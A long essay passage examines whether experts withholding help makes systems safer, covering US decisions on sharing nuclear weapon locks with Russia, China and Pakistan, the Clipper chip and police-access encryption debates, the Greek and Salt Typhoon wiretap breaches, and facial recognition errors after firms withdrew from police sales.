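In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, gave a speech at the University of Michigan describing permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had not asked for the locks, but the Kennedy administration wanted Soviet leaders to hear about them and install something similar. McNaughton explained what the locks were for but not how to build them, which was enough for a country with good engineers. Soviet weapons later had coded locks, but it is uncertain how much the speech contributed.

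The help to Russia, which Ding dates from 1994 to 2007, went much further. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, leaving thousands of warheads in a country that could barely pay its guards. The United States paid for armoured blankets and safer railcars for moving warheads. In December 1994 the two governments also agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security, so weapons designers from both countries discussed how their warheads might behave in a fire or a crash. According to Sanger and Broad's sources, both countries declassified some information about warheads to speed this up.

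Both sides wanted this exchange. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the Russian weapons laboratories opened a dialogue with the American ones in early 1992. He first visited the Russian laboratories that year. Nobody has confirmed the loss of a Russian warhead during the turmoil that followed. The American help probably contributed to this, but so did Russia's own guards and locks, and nobody can tell how many warheads would have gone missing without the exchange.

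### China

Agnew visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 1982, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He had left the laboratory by then and went as a private citizen. The Chinese let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home. They also asked for help with PALs, and he passed the request on to Washington. Energy Department officials replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

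The question came up again in the 1990s, the period Ding examines. Hecker visited China twice in 1994 and concluded that its designers had concentrated on making warheads reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive around the core goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire or a crash. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that the United States had adopted to make such accidents rarer. Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker they were particularly interested in safety, and he recommended it to the Energy Department as one of four areas for cooperation.

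The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. According to Sanger and Broad, the Clinton administration also decided that sharing PALs would be too risky, because they might improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. China instead received help with guarding and accounting for plutonium and uranium, including a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998.

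In 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information on the most advanced American warheads, and China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. Several years later a Chinese general offered to resume contact if Washington would state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. The head of the American nuclear security agency was in favour, but the Bush administration would agree only to call it legal. Cooperation continued mainly with China's civilian institutes, and Hecker admits that Americans don't know how much of it reached the weapons sites.

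China's warheads did become safer. Chinese designers said a test on 29 July 1996 had shown that they could use less sensitive explosives. In 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs. Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories have worked together since the early 1990s, mostly on weapons science rather than safety and security. If Hecker is right about the PALs, the American refusal delayed China somewhat and deprived the United States of a rare view of China's weapons programme. Contact has never fully recovered. American and Chinese experts met near Beijing in July 2026 to discuss nuclear security. NTI (2026), the American non-profit that helped to organise the meeting, wrote that strategic competition had "derailed" official engagement.

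### Pakistan

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998. American officials debated sharing security technology with Pakistan then, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they feared that the Taliban or other militants might go after the weapons. Both times, many of the US government's nuclear scientists wanted to share PALs, but the State Department and other agencies ruled that this would be illegal.

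Instead, over the next six years, the Bush administration spent almost $100 million on simpler help, slightly less than 1% of American aid to Pakistan in that period. It paid for fences, surveillance systems, night-vision goggles, helicopters and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistani staff trained in the United States. The money was also supposed to provide a training centre in Pakistan by 2007, but the centre was far from finished late that year.

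It is unclear what the money achieved, because Pakistan often refused to show American officials where or how it used the equipment. Showing them might have revealed where the weapons were. "You are never sure what you really accomplished", a former official told Sanger and Broad. In November 2007, American intelligence agencies concluded that the weapons were safe under the conditions at the time. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) reported that Pakistan's Foreign Office complained that the New York Times had exaggerated the cooperation, and said that its own "red lines" had always been clear.

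Sources also conflict on whether the United States really withheld PALs. *No PALs For Paks* (2007), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, took the Times report as confirmation that it did. But NBC had reported in 2004 that Americans were helping Pakistan develop secret authorisation codes. Robert Windrem, the NBC producer behind that story, told the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) that the two countries had held "table top" discussions of how PALs work. CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) says the accounts may be compatible. Officials had told the Times that the United States shared "ideas" about such locks but not "technologies", and a conversation about how to design a lock could count as sharing ideas. Pakistan denied receiving PALs, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security*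 notes that Pakistan also says it has installed coded locks of its own.

Windrem thinks the distinction hardly matters, because any country that can build a nuclear weapon can easily build a PAL. That is plausible for a four-digit switch, but less plausible for a lock that has to survive an attack by skilled engineers, since American laboratories took years to develop one. No outsider has been able to check what Pakistan installed.

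### Should every nuclear state get the locks?

Agnew thought the refusals were making the world more dangerous. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this", he told Sanger and Broad, and he included Iran if it ever built a bomb. The same argument supports needle exchange. Once a country has nuclear weapons, withholding a lock won't make it give them up, and a lock protects everyone within range. In the formula from the first section, q, the chance that refusing stops the system, was close to zero by the time anyone asked for a PAL.

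Officials who opposed sharing locks worried about rewarding states that build bombs. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons, and helping to install locks would have meant accepting that Pakistan would keep them. Technical help from Washington also brings recognition, which Pakistan did want, even if no government seems likely to build a bomb and suffer years of sanctions for the locks alone. The journalist Steve Coll told CJR that some officials feared losing leverage over Iran, because their case against its nuclear programme depended on other countries taking the treaty seriously. That harm is real, though it would be hard to measure. The hope of disarming Pakistan was never very realistic, and the Bush administration had abandoned it.

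Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the control of nuclear weapons, raised a different problem. A new nuclear state may store the cores of its weapons apart from the rest. A thief then has to rob two sites, and a rogue officer can't fire a weapon quickly. If PALs make the government confident enough to keep complete weapons with its troops, this risk compensation may make the weapons less safe overall.

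Whether a lock reduces the danger of theft depends on how hard it is to defeat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of someone stealing every piece of a dismantled weapon is one in 10,000, and the chance of someone stealing a complete one from a base is one in 200. If a thief can defeat the lock one time in 100, the chance of a usable stolen weapon is one in 20,000, so the lock has halved the danger despite the looser storage. If the lock is crude and fails one time in ten, the chance is one in 2,000, which is five times worse than having no lock and keeping the pieces apart. An excellent PAL could therefore make up for much looser storage, but it would not stop a leader from launching ready weapons in a panic.

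American history supports Feaver. Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to put PALs on them. The armed forces, which had resisted PALs, came to accept them partly because locked weapons could be spread across more bases in a crisis without the President losing control. Feaver's argument is weaker where a government is going to raise its readiness anyway. Pakistan was widely reported to store its warheads separately from its missiles around 2001, but by 2011 it was testing a short-range battlefield missile, a type of weapon that is of little use if its warhead is stored separately.

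### What the treaty forbids

The officials who turned down Agnew's request in 1982 relied on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anybody, and not to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" manufacture or acquire them. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

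Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak reason for refusing to share nuclear locks with China. It bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or control over them, and a lock on a weapon that China already owned would have given China neither. It also bars them from helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire nuclear weapons, but China didn't fall into that category because it had exploded a nuclear device in 1964. American secrecy laws could still have prevented the sharing.

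In the early 1970s, about a decade before Agnew's request, Washington found a way around the treaty to help France with its warheads. French scientists secretly described their plans to American scientists, who told them whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance", and others called it "20 questions". It let the Americans avoid handing over designs, but it could still transfer a great deal of knowledge, since twenty yes-or-no answers are in principle enough to pick one option out of about a million.

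The legal case against helping Pakistan was much stronger, because Pakistan is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty however many bombs it has. An advanced PAL is built into the warhead, so helping with the lock on a future warhead comes close to helping make the warhead. Supporters of helping Pakistan could still argue that a lock doesn't help anyone manufacture or acquire a bomb that already exists. George Bunn, who helped draft the treaty, told CJR that the treaty was unclear on this point, but he was "reasonably confident" that other agreements and American law prohibited even an exchange of ideas about PALs.

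In practice, CJR explains, governments can often share equipment that has uses outside nuclear weapons, such as fencing and radiation detectors, but not equipment that works only in a weapon. The rule therefore excludes PALs, even though their only purpose is to prevent unauthorised explosions. The rule explains much of what the $100 million could buy. Governments could have agreed on an exception for safety devices, as they have for many other awkward cases in arms control, but they would have had to discuss openly how to help Pakistan keep its bombs.

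### Secrets and hidden switches

The fear of giving away designs was better founded than some critics acknowledged. The knowledge that makes a warhead safer often also makes it more effective. China's last nuclear tests, from 1992 to 1996, helped it develop smaller, lighter and safer warheads, according to research by Hui Zhang at Harvard that Hecker cites. If an American had advised China on less sensitive explosives, the advice might also have helped it fit several warheads on one missile.

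In 1999 a panel of experts reported to the head of the CIA that China had also obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel urged the government to assess how much scientific contacts helped safety and arms control before cutting them off. Hecker says Congress ignored this advice in the uproar over the Cox report. He ran one of the laboratories under suspicion, so he has a personal interest in defending the contacts, but the panel had no such interest.

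Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their weapons, and that the whole programme was a way of finding out where the weapons were. These suspicions had some basis, since advanced PALs already accept codes that disable a weapon, and some may allow this from a distance. A government that buys such a device from a rival has to trust that nobody else holds a second code. In 2026 a US appeals court accepted a similar worry about Anthropic's influence over its own AI model.

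Pakistan could not easily have settled the matter by taking the lock apart, because a good PAL resists examination, and the better it does so, the harder it is for the recipient to trust. The United States could have supplied full drawings and let Pakistani engineers check every component, but that would have revealed how to defeat the locks on American weapons. Sharing only the idea avoids this problem, since the recipient builds its own lock and knows what is in it. But the recipient may build it badly, and the country that supplied the idea can't inspect the result.

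### Does trust explain who got help?

Ding's explanation for the four decisions starts with the difference between simple and complex technology. A state can share a simple safety measure in a speech, as McNaughton did, without trusting anyone. Sharing complex technology requires discussing real weapons, and much of what an experienced designer knows isn't written down, so each side has to believe that the other won't use the conversation to steal secrets or plant a trap. Ding argues that this trust comes from regular contact between technical experts, who learn over the years what they can safely discuss. Russian weapons scientists had such contact with their American counterparts, but Pakistani scientists did not.

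The American scientists in China followed almost exactly this theory. Hecker planned to begin with basic science and the protection of nuclear materials, build trust, and then move on to weapons safety, but the programme never reached that last step.

But Chinese and American weapons scientists had been meeting for years. A Chinese delegation that included Yang Fujia, a physicist with close ties to the weapons programme, visited Los Alamos in 1978. Agnew saw the test site in 1982, and another Los Alamos group saw it in 1990. By contrast, Hecker first visited the Russian laboratories in 1992, and the agreement on warhead safety followed less than three years later. American and Soviet scientists had already measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, which helps explain the speed. Ding could also reply that the Russian exchanges were far more intensive than occasional visits to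 China. Even so, the number of years of contact clearly doesn't explain the difference.

Contact may also be as much a result of political decisions as a cause of them. Scientists can meet regularly only if their governments let them. American officials encouraged meetings with Russian scientists because they feared what might happen to Russian weapons, but restricted meetings with Chinese scientists because they feared espionage and worried about China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. If those fears would have kept the United States from sharing PALs with China anyway, the lack of contact wasn't the real reason.

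The table compares Ding's explanation with three others. Apart from the legal status, the entries are rough judgements.

| Recipient | What it received | Contact between weapons scientists | Recognised by the treaty | Fear of losing control of weapons | Possible gain in warhead design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The idea of a basic PAL | Very little | No treaty yet | Moderate | Almost none |
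| Russia | Complex safety technology | Extensive | Yes | High | Small |
| China | Help with nuclear materials | Some, then almost none | Yes | Lower | Large |
| Pakistan | Guarding equipment, perhaps ideas about PALs | Very little | No | High | Large |

The law can't explain why Russia and China were treated differently, because the treaty gives them the same status. Fear of losing control of weapons can't explain Pakistan, whose arsenal many American experts considered among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but so does how much the other country could gain in warhead design. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only 45, so Russian designers had much less to learn from Americans. Hecker wrote that the Americans worked with the Russians "as peers", whereas China would clearly have more to learn. Both explanations may be partly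 right, and four cases aren't enough to separate them. That would take a rival with a lot to gain whose scientists were in close contact with American ones. China might have become that case if the programme of the 1990s had survived.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the same history to AI. It suggests that the United States may want to keep its competitors safer for its own sake, and that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But it warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, and concludes that it may be safer to discuss how to manage risks and report incidents. Such discussions are more like the fences Pakistan received than the nuclear locks the United States withheld. They would give away little, but might not do much about a fault inside the system.

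### No known accident

Nobody has traced an accidental nuclear explosion or an unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon to help the United States withheld from China or Pakistan. This counts against the claim that the refusals made a disaster likely, but it is weak evidence that they were safe, because such disasters would be rare with or without the help.

Pakistan has had tested nuclear weapons for 28 years without an unauthorised explosion. If the lack of American locks had created a 1% chance of one every year, there would still be a 75% chance of getting through 28 years without one. At 10% a year, that chance would be about 5%. So the record makes very large risks unlikely but is almost no evidence about smaller ones, which could still matter a great deal. If a missing lock added a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an explosion that killed 100,000 people, the expected loss would be 100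 lives a year.

Near misses would be more informative, but governments hide them. The public learned only decades later how close one American bomb had come to exploding when a B-52 broke up over North Carolina in 1961. A similar accident in China or Pakistan might still be secret.

The evidence that refusing to help made these weapons less safe is therefore mixed. China's warheads in 1994 had real weaknesses that American experts knew how to reduce, and the refusal to discuss them probably left the weapons more dangerous for at least a few years. But because the United States refused openly, China and Pakistan knew what they hadn't received and could look for locks elsewhere. Each also had a strong interest in keeping control of its own weapons. If the United States had instead supplied a lock with a hidden flaw, or with the kill switch that Pakistan feared, they might have kept complete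 weapons close to their troops and relied on a device that didn't protect them.

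## Wiretap access and facial recognition

In April 1993 the US government openly proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble its citizens' phone calls to keep out eavesdroppers but leave the police a way to listen. Pakistani officials feared that an American nuclear lock would come with a similar second key, but a hidden one. Most independent cryptographers opposed the chip, and many have argued against every similar scheme since. In 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft said they would not supply American police with facial recognition, a very different kind of surveillance.

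### The Clipper chip

Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the Clipper chip was developed, describes its history in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed Clipper as an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to the new chip and agreed to buy many of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each. It could also put pressure on other companies, because American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, but would let companies export products containing Clipper freely.

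Cryptographers outside the government learned about the scheme from the *New York Times*. The NSA kept the cipher and many other details secret, but it explained the outline:

1. Two phones agreed on a fresh secret key and scrambled the call with it.
2. The chip also sent a 128-bit block of data. The block held the chip's serial number (32 bits), a copy of the call's key that the chip had encrypted with its own unique key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), which is a short number that helps a receiver to detect a fake. The chip then encrypted the whole block.
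3. Police with a warrant would record the call and the block, decrypt the block and read the serial number. Two agencies each held a share of that chip's unique key. By combining the shares, the police could recover the call's key and listen.
4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt a call until it had a valid block, so callers couldn't simply leave the block out.

In 1994 Blaze found a way around the last step. The receiving chip didn't have the other chip's unique key, so it couldn't check whether the block contained a usable copy of the call's key. It could only test the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A caller could have a computer try random blocks until one passed, then send it. The NSA's strong cipher would still protect the call, but the police would find nothing useful in the block.

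The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994), the US standards agency, answered that the government had met its basic design objective of giving users "very secure communications" that still allowed lawful wiretaps. NIST was right about the security, because Blaze's trick didn't let a stranger listen to anybody's calls. But it was wrong about the wiretaps, because the trick let a criminal use the government's own cipher to shut the police out, which defeated the reason for building the chip.

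Blaze had agreed to help the NSA, which invited him to its headquarters, gave him a sample device and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He was an outsider with a card reader, and he found a fault that the chip's designers, working in secret, had either missed or accepted. They could have fixed it with a longer checksum, since forging a 32-bit one would have taken about four billion tries. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves and the chip made encryption expensive just as ordinary software was making it almost free. Only AT&T ever produced a full Clipper product, and the government had given up on the scheme by the end of the decade.

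### Why cryptographers won't design a replacement

In 2014 and 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for companies to guarantee the police access to encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists, including Blaze, responded in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They did not object to lawful surveillance orders, but they thought nobody could safely build such access into the world's phones and messaging apps.

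Part of their argument is about how long keys last. A modern messaging app makes a new key for each exchange and then destroys it, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. If the police may need those messages, somebody has to keep a key that opens them, and whoever steals that key can read them too. Engineers would normally store such a key offline or divide it among several keepers, but the police want access quickly, which makes both precautions impractical. In many current systems, anyone with the key to a conversation can also forge messages in it.

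Giving police access also makes software more complicated, and complicated software has more faults. Phone companies use fairly similar equipment, but hundreds of thousands of developers write apps, and all of them would have to add and test the access feature. Testing would be harder than usual because the feature has to work without the user noticing.

Other governments would want access too. If a British developer's app has users in China, Chinese police could demand the same access as British police. An engineer can specify that only the recipient may read a message, but it is much harder to add an exception for an honest police force with a proper warrant, because software can't determine which police forces are honest. Parnas made a similar objection to missile defence, arguing that nobody could specify what the shield would face.

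Abelson and colleagues accept that spare keys can work on a small scale. Many companies keep them for their employees' laptops, and this works tolerably well for one employer under one legal system. The FBI and the British government hadn't published a design, so Abelson and colleagues analysed their own guess at what officials wanted. Their verdict that the proposals were unworkable is therefore the judgement of experienced engineers, not a proof. Their record supports that judgement, because in 1997 many of them reviewed the openly proposed schemes for storing spare keys and found serious flaws in every one.

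### What governments do when experts refuse

In a speech in October 2014, Comey had argued that criminals and spies would attack any weakness, so engineers should plan for police access while designing a product. Otherwise, he said, the police would need "a patchwork solution when law enforcement comes knocking after the fact". This is a version of the worry that refusing makes a system less safe, because governments will spy on some suspects whatever cryptographers do, and will use cruder methods if they don't have built-in access.

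In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then paid an outside company to break into the phone. Such hacking depends on faults that the manufacturer hasn't repaired, so an agency that relies on it has a reason to keep those faults secret. In 2017 criminals and foreign governments got hold of a hacking tool that the NSA had lost control of. The WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals, among many other victims. The NSA had built the tool for spying abroad, not because a company had refused a police request, but tools used to get around such a refusal carry the same danger.

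A refusal by Apple harmed its customers in Britain more directly. In February 2025, after newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest form of backup encryption from British users rather than build that access. Customers elsewhere kept the protection, and Apple at least told its British users what they had lost.

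One advantage of hacking over built-in access is that it usually takes effort for each target, so the police can break into a suspect's phone but can't easily do the same to everyone. Blaze thinks encryption has pushed the police towards more reliable and accountable methods. He points out that American police met encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps they reported for 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures are old, and encrypted messaging has since become normal, so they are weak evidence of how much encryption hinders the police today. They do show that the FBI was wrong in 1992 when it warned that wiretaps might be useless within three years.

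### The Greek wiretaps

Phone companies had built the kind of access that app developers were resisting. A phone exchange built for wiretapping can copy a call and send the copy to the police. In Greece, somebody used this feature to spy on the government.

*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs what happened from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. In early 2003 Vodafone Greece upgraded the software in its exchanges, which the Swedish company Ericsson had made. The upgrade included the code that copies calls. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that staff use to enter and manage warrants. That program keeps its own list of authorised taps, which an auditor can compare with the taps that are actually running. Vodafone therefore had an ability to tap phones that it hadn't asked for, and it lacked the normal means of checking for abuse.

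In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders added about 6,500 lines of code to three telephone exchanges. Their program copied calls from about 100 phones to prepaid mobiles. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the American embassy. The program left itself out of the lists technicians use to see what is running, and the intruders could switch off the activity log by typing six spaces after a harmless command.

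The taps ran until March 2005. Vodafone found them only because the intruders botched an update to their program in January, which stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson's engineers investigated the failed messages and discovered the code. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed at once, which probably warned the intruders. The company also lost or destroyed access logs and visitor books that might have identified them. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million.

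Better security would have helped. The exchanges kept their activity logs for only five days, because billing records took up the space. Vodafone had enough data to notice that the same few mobiles received a call whenever certain important people used their phones, but nobody was checking for this. The missing audit program might have helped less than it seems, because the intruders hid their list of targets in their own part of the computer's memory, and people who could do that might have deceived an auditor as well. Without Ericsson's copying code, they would have had to write their own, which would have been more difficult and easier to notice, but they had considerable skill, so this might not have stopped them.

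The Greek exchanges were not unusually weak. Abelson and colleagues report that when the NSA tested phone exchanges built to comply with wiretap laws, it found security problems in every one that manufacturers submitted. A boycott doesn't explain these problems, because the manufacturers had agreed to build the access and had every reason to do it well. In Italy, Telecom Italia insiders who were authorized to use the equipment appear to have enabled the tapping of about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. Better code does little to prevent this kind of misuse by employees who already have access.

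### Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required American phone networks to be wiretap-ready since 1994. In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had broken into American phone companies. Some official counts put the number of companies at at least eight, others at at least nine. According to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), the hackers reached the systems that hold police wiretap requests at several of these companies. They also targeted the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 election campaign.

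Those systems look like the concentrated target that Abelson and colleagues had warned about, but the hackers don't seem to have got in through them. In August 2025, American agencies and their allies reported in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025) that the hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known faults, including one in Cisco networking equipment that dated from 2018. Investigators had not seen them use any previously unknown faults. The agencies also admitted that they still knew too little about how the hackers first got into many networks.

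Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024) reports that a senior FBI official described the wiretap systems as just one of several targets. The hackers could also make a captured router send them a copy of its traffic. If Congress had never passed CALEA, they could still have broken into the companies and collected a great deal, but they could not have found such a convenient record of whom the American police were watching. That record would show China which of its spies the FBI had discovered.

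In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a breach of one of its own systems, which stores similar records of whom its surveillance targets call. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the intruders got in through a third party and that the Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident". Investigators suspect China but have not publicly confirmed it.

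More expert help would probably have prevented many of the phone company intrusions, but the companies mostly needed ordinary work from people they could already hire. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, ruled that CALEA required them to secure their networks. Its examples included changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login and fixing known flaws. The FCC reversed this ruling in November 2025, after a change of administration. Its *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) argues that the earlier ruling misread the law and that companies had agreed to make many of these improvements voluntarily.

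One commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected to the order, saying the attack had shown that companies have little incentive to fix such weaknesses (Gomez, 2025). According to a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the companies had provided no evidence that the hackers were gone. In February 2026 an FBI official still described the group as a broad threat (CyberScoop, 2026).

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had also withheld a 2022 report, written for the agency, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. The privacy group EPIC obtained the report through a lawsuit and published it in November 2026. Senator Ron Wyden thinks that earlier publication would have given Congress time to set security standards and prevent the intrusions. His argument is only partly convincing, because the report is about the old protocols that phone networks use to exchange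 calls and messages. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites one former official who said that the hackers used one of these protocols for some early reconnaissance, but both that official and a second one said that the hackers did not use it to get in. Standards written in response to the report would have helped only if they had also covered passwords and repairs.

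The wiretap access was the main weakness in Greece, while in the United States it made a break-in more damaging but was not the main cause. Calls were exposed in both countries because phone companies can access the calls they carry. A message is safer when only the sender and recipient have the key. The government turned out to need this kind of encryption, which the cryptographers' refusal had protected. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use apps that provide it, although the FBI had complained about such apps for a decade.

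### Errors in facial recognition

Facial recognition is a harder case, because experts clearly can make it more accurate. A program converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. Police can use it to compare a picture from a security camera with millions of mugshots or driving licence photos.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew wide attention to facial recognition's errors in "Gender Shades" (2018). They tested whether programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but Microsoft's misclassified 21% of darker-skinned women and the other two about 35%.

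Pressure from two outside researchers quickly led the three companies to make large improvements. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test the following year, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. It was 31% for Amazon's program, which the first study had not included.

Guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising who the person is. NIST tested recognition in 2019, using 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photos. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Some algorithms from China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photos matters. One of the most accurate algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC, showed no detectable racial difference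 in false matches when it searched a large database.

NIST still tests new algorithms as developers submit them. The best can now find the right person among 12 million mugshots more than 99% of the time, and they miss people of different races at similar rates. False matches have become rarer for everyone, but most algorithms still produce more of them for women and for people from West Africa and parts of Asia. NIST's best results come from clear, well-lit photos, but detectives often have a blurred picture taken from above.

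### What happened after three companies withdrew

George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 led to protests across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its facial recognition program, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it. Congress hadn't passed such a law by the end of 2025.

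The withdrawals had very little effect on the police. Microsoft said it had never sold them the technology, and most departments already used specialists such as NEC, the French company Idemia and the American company Rank One. Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photos from the web without asking the people in them, expanded quickly. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. That year IBM took a contract to work on a biometrics system for the British government, though it said this did not break its promise.

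There is no good evidence that the withdrawals made police searches less accurate. Microsoft had done well in NIST's tests, but so had NEC and Idemia, and Amazon had not submitted its program. Both r and q in the earlier formula were small, because the companies could have added little to what their rivals already offered and had little chance of stopping police use by leaving. The withdrawals may still have helped the campaigners who persuaded several American cities to ban or restrict the technology.

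Wrongful arrests continued. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted at least eight people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Most of them were Black. One was Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. In 2025 New York police held Trevis Williams for more than two days over a crime committed by a man about eight inches shorter than him. The true number of such arrests is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology.

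A more accurate program might have prevented some of these arrests, but so would checking the suspect's height. Police also tend to misuse even good matches. They search millions of photos for the face most like the one on camera, then put that face in a line-up and ask a witness to choose. The witness picks the person who looks like the culprit, and the police treat this as independent confirmation. If the culprit isn't in the database, a better program may find a more convincing lookalike. In 2024 Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on a match or on a line-up that followed directly from one. That rule should protect people whichever company supplies the software.

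Police can also undo an engineer's improvement by changing a setting. The program reports a match when the similarity between two faces exceeds a threshold, and lowering the threshold flags more culprits but also more innocent people. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British police leaders had raised the threshold on their national database after learning that its results were biased. They lowered it again after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Government tests found that at a low setting, searches produced false matches for 5.5% of Black people and 0.04% of white people.

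### Hassein's objection

Nabil Hassein, a Black programmer and teacher in New York, questioned the effort to fix these errors in "Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition" (2017). Campaigners were asking companies to train their programs on more Black faces. Hassein argued that the police and other powerful institutions would control the technology. They already watched Black people more closely than others, and Hassein thought a program that recognised Black faces better would make this surveillance easier. Hassein wanted Black technologists to oppose the technology instead of improving it.

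Hassein's argument against improving facial recognition is strongest when the program fails to find someone who is in the database, because fixing these misses makes surveillance more complete. When the program picks the wrong person, an innocent stranger may go to jail. Hassein could oppose fixing the misses and still want fewer false matches, but engineers can't easily separate the two. Better training usually reduces both errors, and the police can then choose a threshold that turns most of the improvement into extra identifications.

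Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches a year on pictures of Black suspects, and its program finds the right person in 50% of searches and gets a false match in 1%. The force makes 5,000 correct identifications and 100 false ones. Engineers then improve the program so that it finds the right person in 80% of searches and gets a false match in 0.1%. If the better results lead the force to run 50,000 searches a year, it will make 40,000 correct identifications and 50 false ones. The engineers have halved the harm from malfunctions, and the police identify eight times as many people.

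Whether this is an improvement depends on whom the police are looking for. If most searches are for suspects in murders and robberies, many Black families will be safer, since Black Americans are also more likely than white Americans to be murdered or robbed. If the police are identifying people at protests, the extra 35,000 identifications are intended-use harm on a large scale. Buolamwini and Gebru knew of this danger and discussed police surveillance as well as accuracy in their paper. Buolamwini has since campaigned for limits on police use. Hassein's objection applies more to companies that treat a better error rate as enough reason to sell.

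The drone engineer's repair protects people on a bus and endangers people in a truck. More accurate facial recognition may make the same person safer from wrongful arrest and easier to follow home from a meeting, so an engineer can't decide whether to help by asking which group matters more. An engineer who wants only the protection should work on restraining the police, through measures such as a record of every search, a match threshold that officers can't lower, and independent tests like those of Buolamwini and Raji.

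Cryptographers can refuse a government's request for a spare key without making the system less safe. More skill can reduce the risk, but the key remains dangerous as long as it exists, so leaving it out protects people from both thieves and abusive officials. Refusing does leave police unable to solve some crimes and leads them to hack instead, but the history of phone wiretaps is mostly evidence against the claim that refusing makes communications less secure.

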